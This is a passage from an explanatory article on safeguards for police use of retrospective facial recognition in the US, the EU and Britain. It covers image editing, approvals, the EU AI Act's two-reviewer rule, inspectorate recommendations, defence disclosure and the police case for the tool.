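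Reviewers may also be comparing a candidate with an altered picture. The inspectors found that NYPD software included a paintbrush and other editing tools beyond what policy allowed. Officials acknowledged that some former examiners had edited images extensively but said current staff do not. According to NACDL, edits in American investigations have included pasting another person's eyes over closed ones and replacing the lower half of a face with one found online. The software may then find somebody who resembles the edits. A New York law passed in 2025 requires the NYPD to keep both the original and the altered image and to audit its use of facial recognition every year. The department had rejected similar recommendations in 2022.

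Approval can also become a formality. Over two years, the NYPD logged 98 approved requests for US Customs and Border Protection to search photographs outside the force's own collection. The records contain no refusals and little explanation of the approvals. If the approvers had turned down one request in 20 on average, the chance of all 98 being approved would be below 1%. The approvers must have refused very rarely, or the force did not record refusals.

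One detective bypassed the approval process by asking a fire marshal to search Clearview AI for Zuhdi Ahmed, a student protester. A judge found that this broke NYPD policy, and the court dismissed Ahmed's case, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*.

### Two reviewers under European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for checking a match, as part of its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI. These cover remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, whether from live cameras or recorded video.

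Suppliers must provide these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, override their results and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone probably achieves little, since the Kent students whom researchers had warned about wrong labels still followed many of them.

The article also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state could therefore exempt its police, but they are not exempt automatically.

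A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of wrong matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 9%. But suppose a fifth of the wrong matches are near-doubles, which each reviewer accepts 90% of the time, while each accepts only 15% of the others. Each reviewer still accepts 30% overall, but both now accept 18%. The second check would add even less if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer. The article requires separate verification but does not specify whether the first answer must stay hidden.

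Article 26 also bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on somebody based solely on the result of a retrospective search. Like the American rules, it does not specify how much corroboration they need.

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027. So it is too early to know how police will use the exception or whether two reviewers will make fewer mistakes.

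### British recommendations and the promised law

No comprehensive law governs British police use of retrospective facial recognition. In an inspection report published in November 2026, HMICFRS made 16 recommendations to improve national and local governance, set clear national standards, make use more consistent, ensure proper supervision, and improve guidance and training, especially training for investigators.

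Supervision could do more than training if it happened before an arrest. A sergeant who had to see the corroborating evidence first could stop an investigator who had misunderstood the rule or had not found time to follow it, whereas a review of the file a month later would be too late. But the inspectorate can only recommend changes, and forces have to carry them out.

The government published its plans on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its response to a public consultation. According to Biometric Update, the government intends to legislate through the Police Reform Bill. Until Parliament passes a law, the requirement to corroborate a match comes mainly from guidance. The legal test for an arrest is still reasonable suspicion, which helps explain how Thames Valley Police could defend Alvi Choudhury's arrest as lawful.

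A statute could require corroboration before an arrest and define what counts as corroboration. Big Brother Watch, one of the main critics of facial recognition, accepts that retrospective searches may have a place if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has been pressing forces to improve. Its *Facial recognition in policing* describes mixed results from audits of five forces. The forces accepted all 107 of the regulator's recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. In a later audit of the Metropolitan Police, the regulator made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent, and 11 on live facial recognition, none urgent.

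Most of this work concerns how forces handle data, although the regulator also asks them to check that their systems are accurate. A force could delete its images on time and document its legal basis but still arrest the wrong person, and it could accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The rules rely on five main safeguards, which address different failures.

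| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reviewer | Accepting a lookalike | Good for choosing reviewers by testing them, weak for short courses |
| Blind second review | Following the software or a colleague | Experiments show the influence, and combining separate judgements can improve accuracy |
| Corroboration independent of the search | Arresting on likeness alone | Case histories show what it would have caught, but not how many arrests it prevents |
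| Disclosure to the defence | Courts and defendants not knowing how police identified somebody | Individual cases in which it exposed a weak identification |
| Logging and audit | Breaches of the rules that nobody notices | Finds breaches, but may not reduce errors by itself |

Corroboration can show that a match is only a lookalike, even after two careful reviewers have accepted it. It could also have prevented Jason Vernau's arrest, which better face matching could not have done.

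Wrongful arrests are probably rare, so direct evidence on them is hard to collect. Suppose 1% of arrests after a match are wrongful and a new rule would halve that. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 4,700 arrests after a match under each set of rules, and police would have to find out which of the people arrested were innocent. A force can more easily measure how many arrest files contain independent evidence dated before the arrest. That would show whether officers follow the rule, but not whether it prevents mistakes.

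Logs need enough detail for an audit. An auditor cannot tell from a tick beside "supervisor reviewed" whether the supervisor saw other evidence, such as a phone record, or just looked at the same two photographs. They would also need the failed searches, any edits to the probe image and what eventually happened to the suspect.

### What the defence can see

American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the accused, known as Brady material after a Supreme Court case. NACDL argues that a face search can produce such evidence in two ways. It may weaken the case that the defendant is the culprit, for example because the probe image was poor or another candidate looked just as likely. It may also give the defence grounds to question a witness, including the officer who chose the candidate. A defence lawyer would clearly want to know about the failed search in Trevis Williams's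 case.

Lawyers can only ask for the details of a search if they suspect that one took place. NACDL suggests that they ask in every case where the culprit's identity is disputed and police have a photograph or video. Prosecutors must then either deny that police used facial recognition or hand over the records. But few agencies had rules for keeping those records, so the candidate list or the examiner's notes may no longer exist. British prosecutors also have to disclose material that could weaken their case, but they can only disclose details of a search if police kept a record of it.

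Courts may still scrutinize what police do after a facial recognition search, even when police treat the match only as a lead. In the New York case *People v. Gomez*, police sent video of the crime to an officer who had previously arrested the man the search returned. The court accepted that the match itself was not the basis for the arrest, but ordered a hearing on whether sending the video to that officer was an unduly suggestive way to identify the man.

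Disclosure after someone is charged comes too late to prevent the arrest, and a defendant in jail may not be able to wait for it. Nijeer Parks considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence. Police could instead describe the search in the application for an arrest warrant, along with the image quality, any failed searches and the evidence they found afterwards. A judge could then refuse the warrant.

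### The police case for keeping the tool

Police argue that a face search can save a lot of time. *Police use of facial recognition* cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around 14 days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. The force used it on CCTV images, including some from a bus, to help find Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off the bus. He was jailed for life. Searches can also identify missing people and the dead, and they reduce the need to publish a suspect's picture, which HMICFRS counts as a benefit.

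The comparison of 14 days with minutes covers only the time to identify somebody, not the time to corroborate the match. But if corroboration took two days, police would still save about 12 days. That saving is a reason both to allow searches and to require further evidence before an arrest. The average benefit is less certain than the individual successes, because Biometric Update reported that the inspectors found forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from the technology.

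Mike Ricupero, a former commander of the NYPD's Real Time Crime Center, also thinks that detectives can use matches safely if they treat them as leads. In Police1's *Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it's being used?*, he describes a checklist for investigators that covers where the matched person was at the time of the crime, whether he lived in New York, and whether he was in prison, in hospital or abroad.

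These questions are quick and could clear many innocent people, but they do not corroborate a match. Millions of people lived in New York and were not in prison or hospital on the day of any given robbery, so an innocent lookalike could easily pass most of the checks. A detective should stop if the answers rule the candidate out and otherwise keep looking for evidence.

A strict rule can make it harder to get evidence that would confirm or refute a match. Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, American police have generally needed a warrant to obtain a detailed history of a phone's location. A warrant requires probable cause, which a match alone does not provide under the NYPD's rule, so detectives who have only a match could be unable to get that history.

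Police can begin with enquiries that do not need a warrant, such as comparing the candidate's height with the witness's description, looking for his car in number plate records, asking the shop about the payment or inviting him to explain where he was. If one of these produced independent evidence, a judge might grant a warrant for the phone records, which police could check before deciding whether to arrest him.
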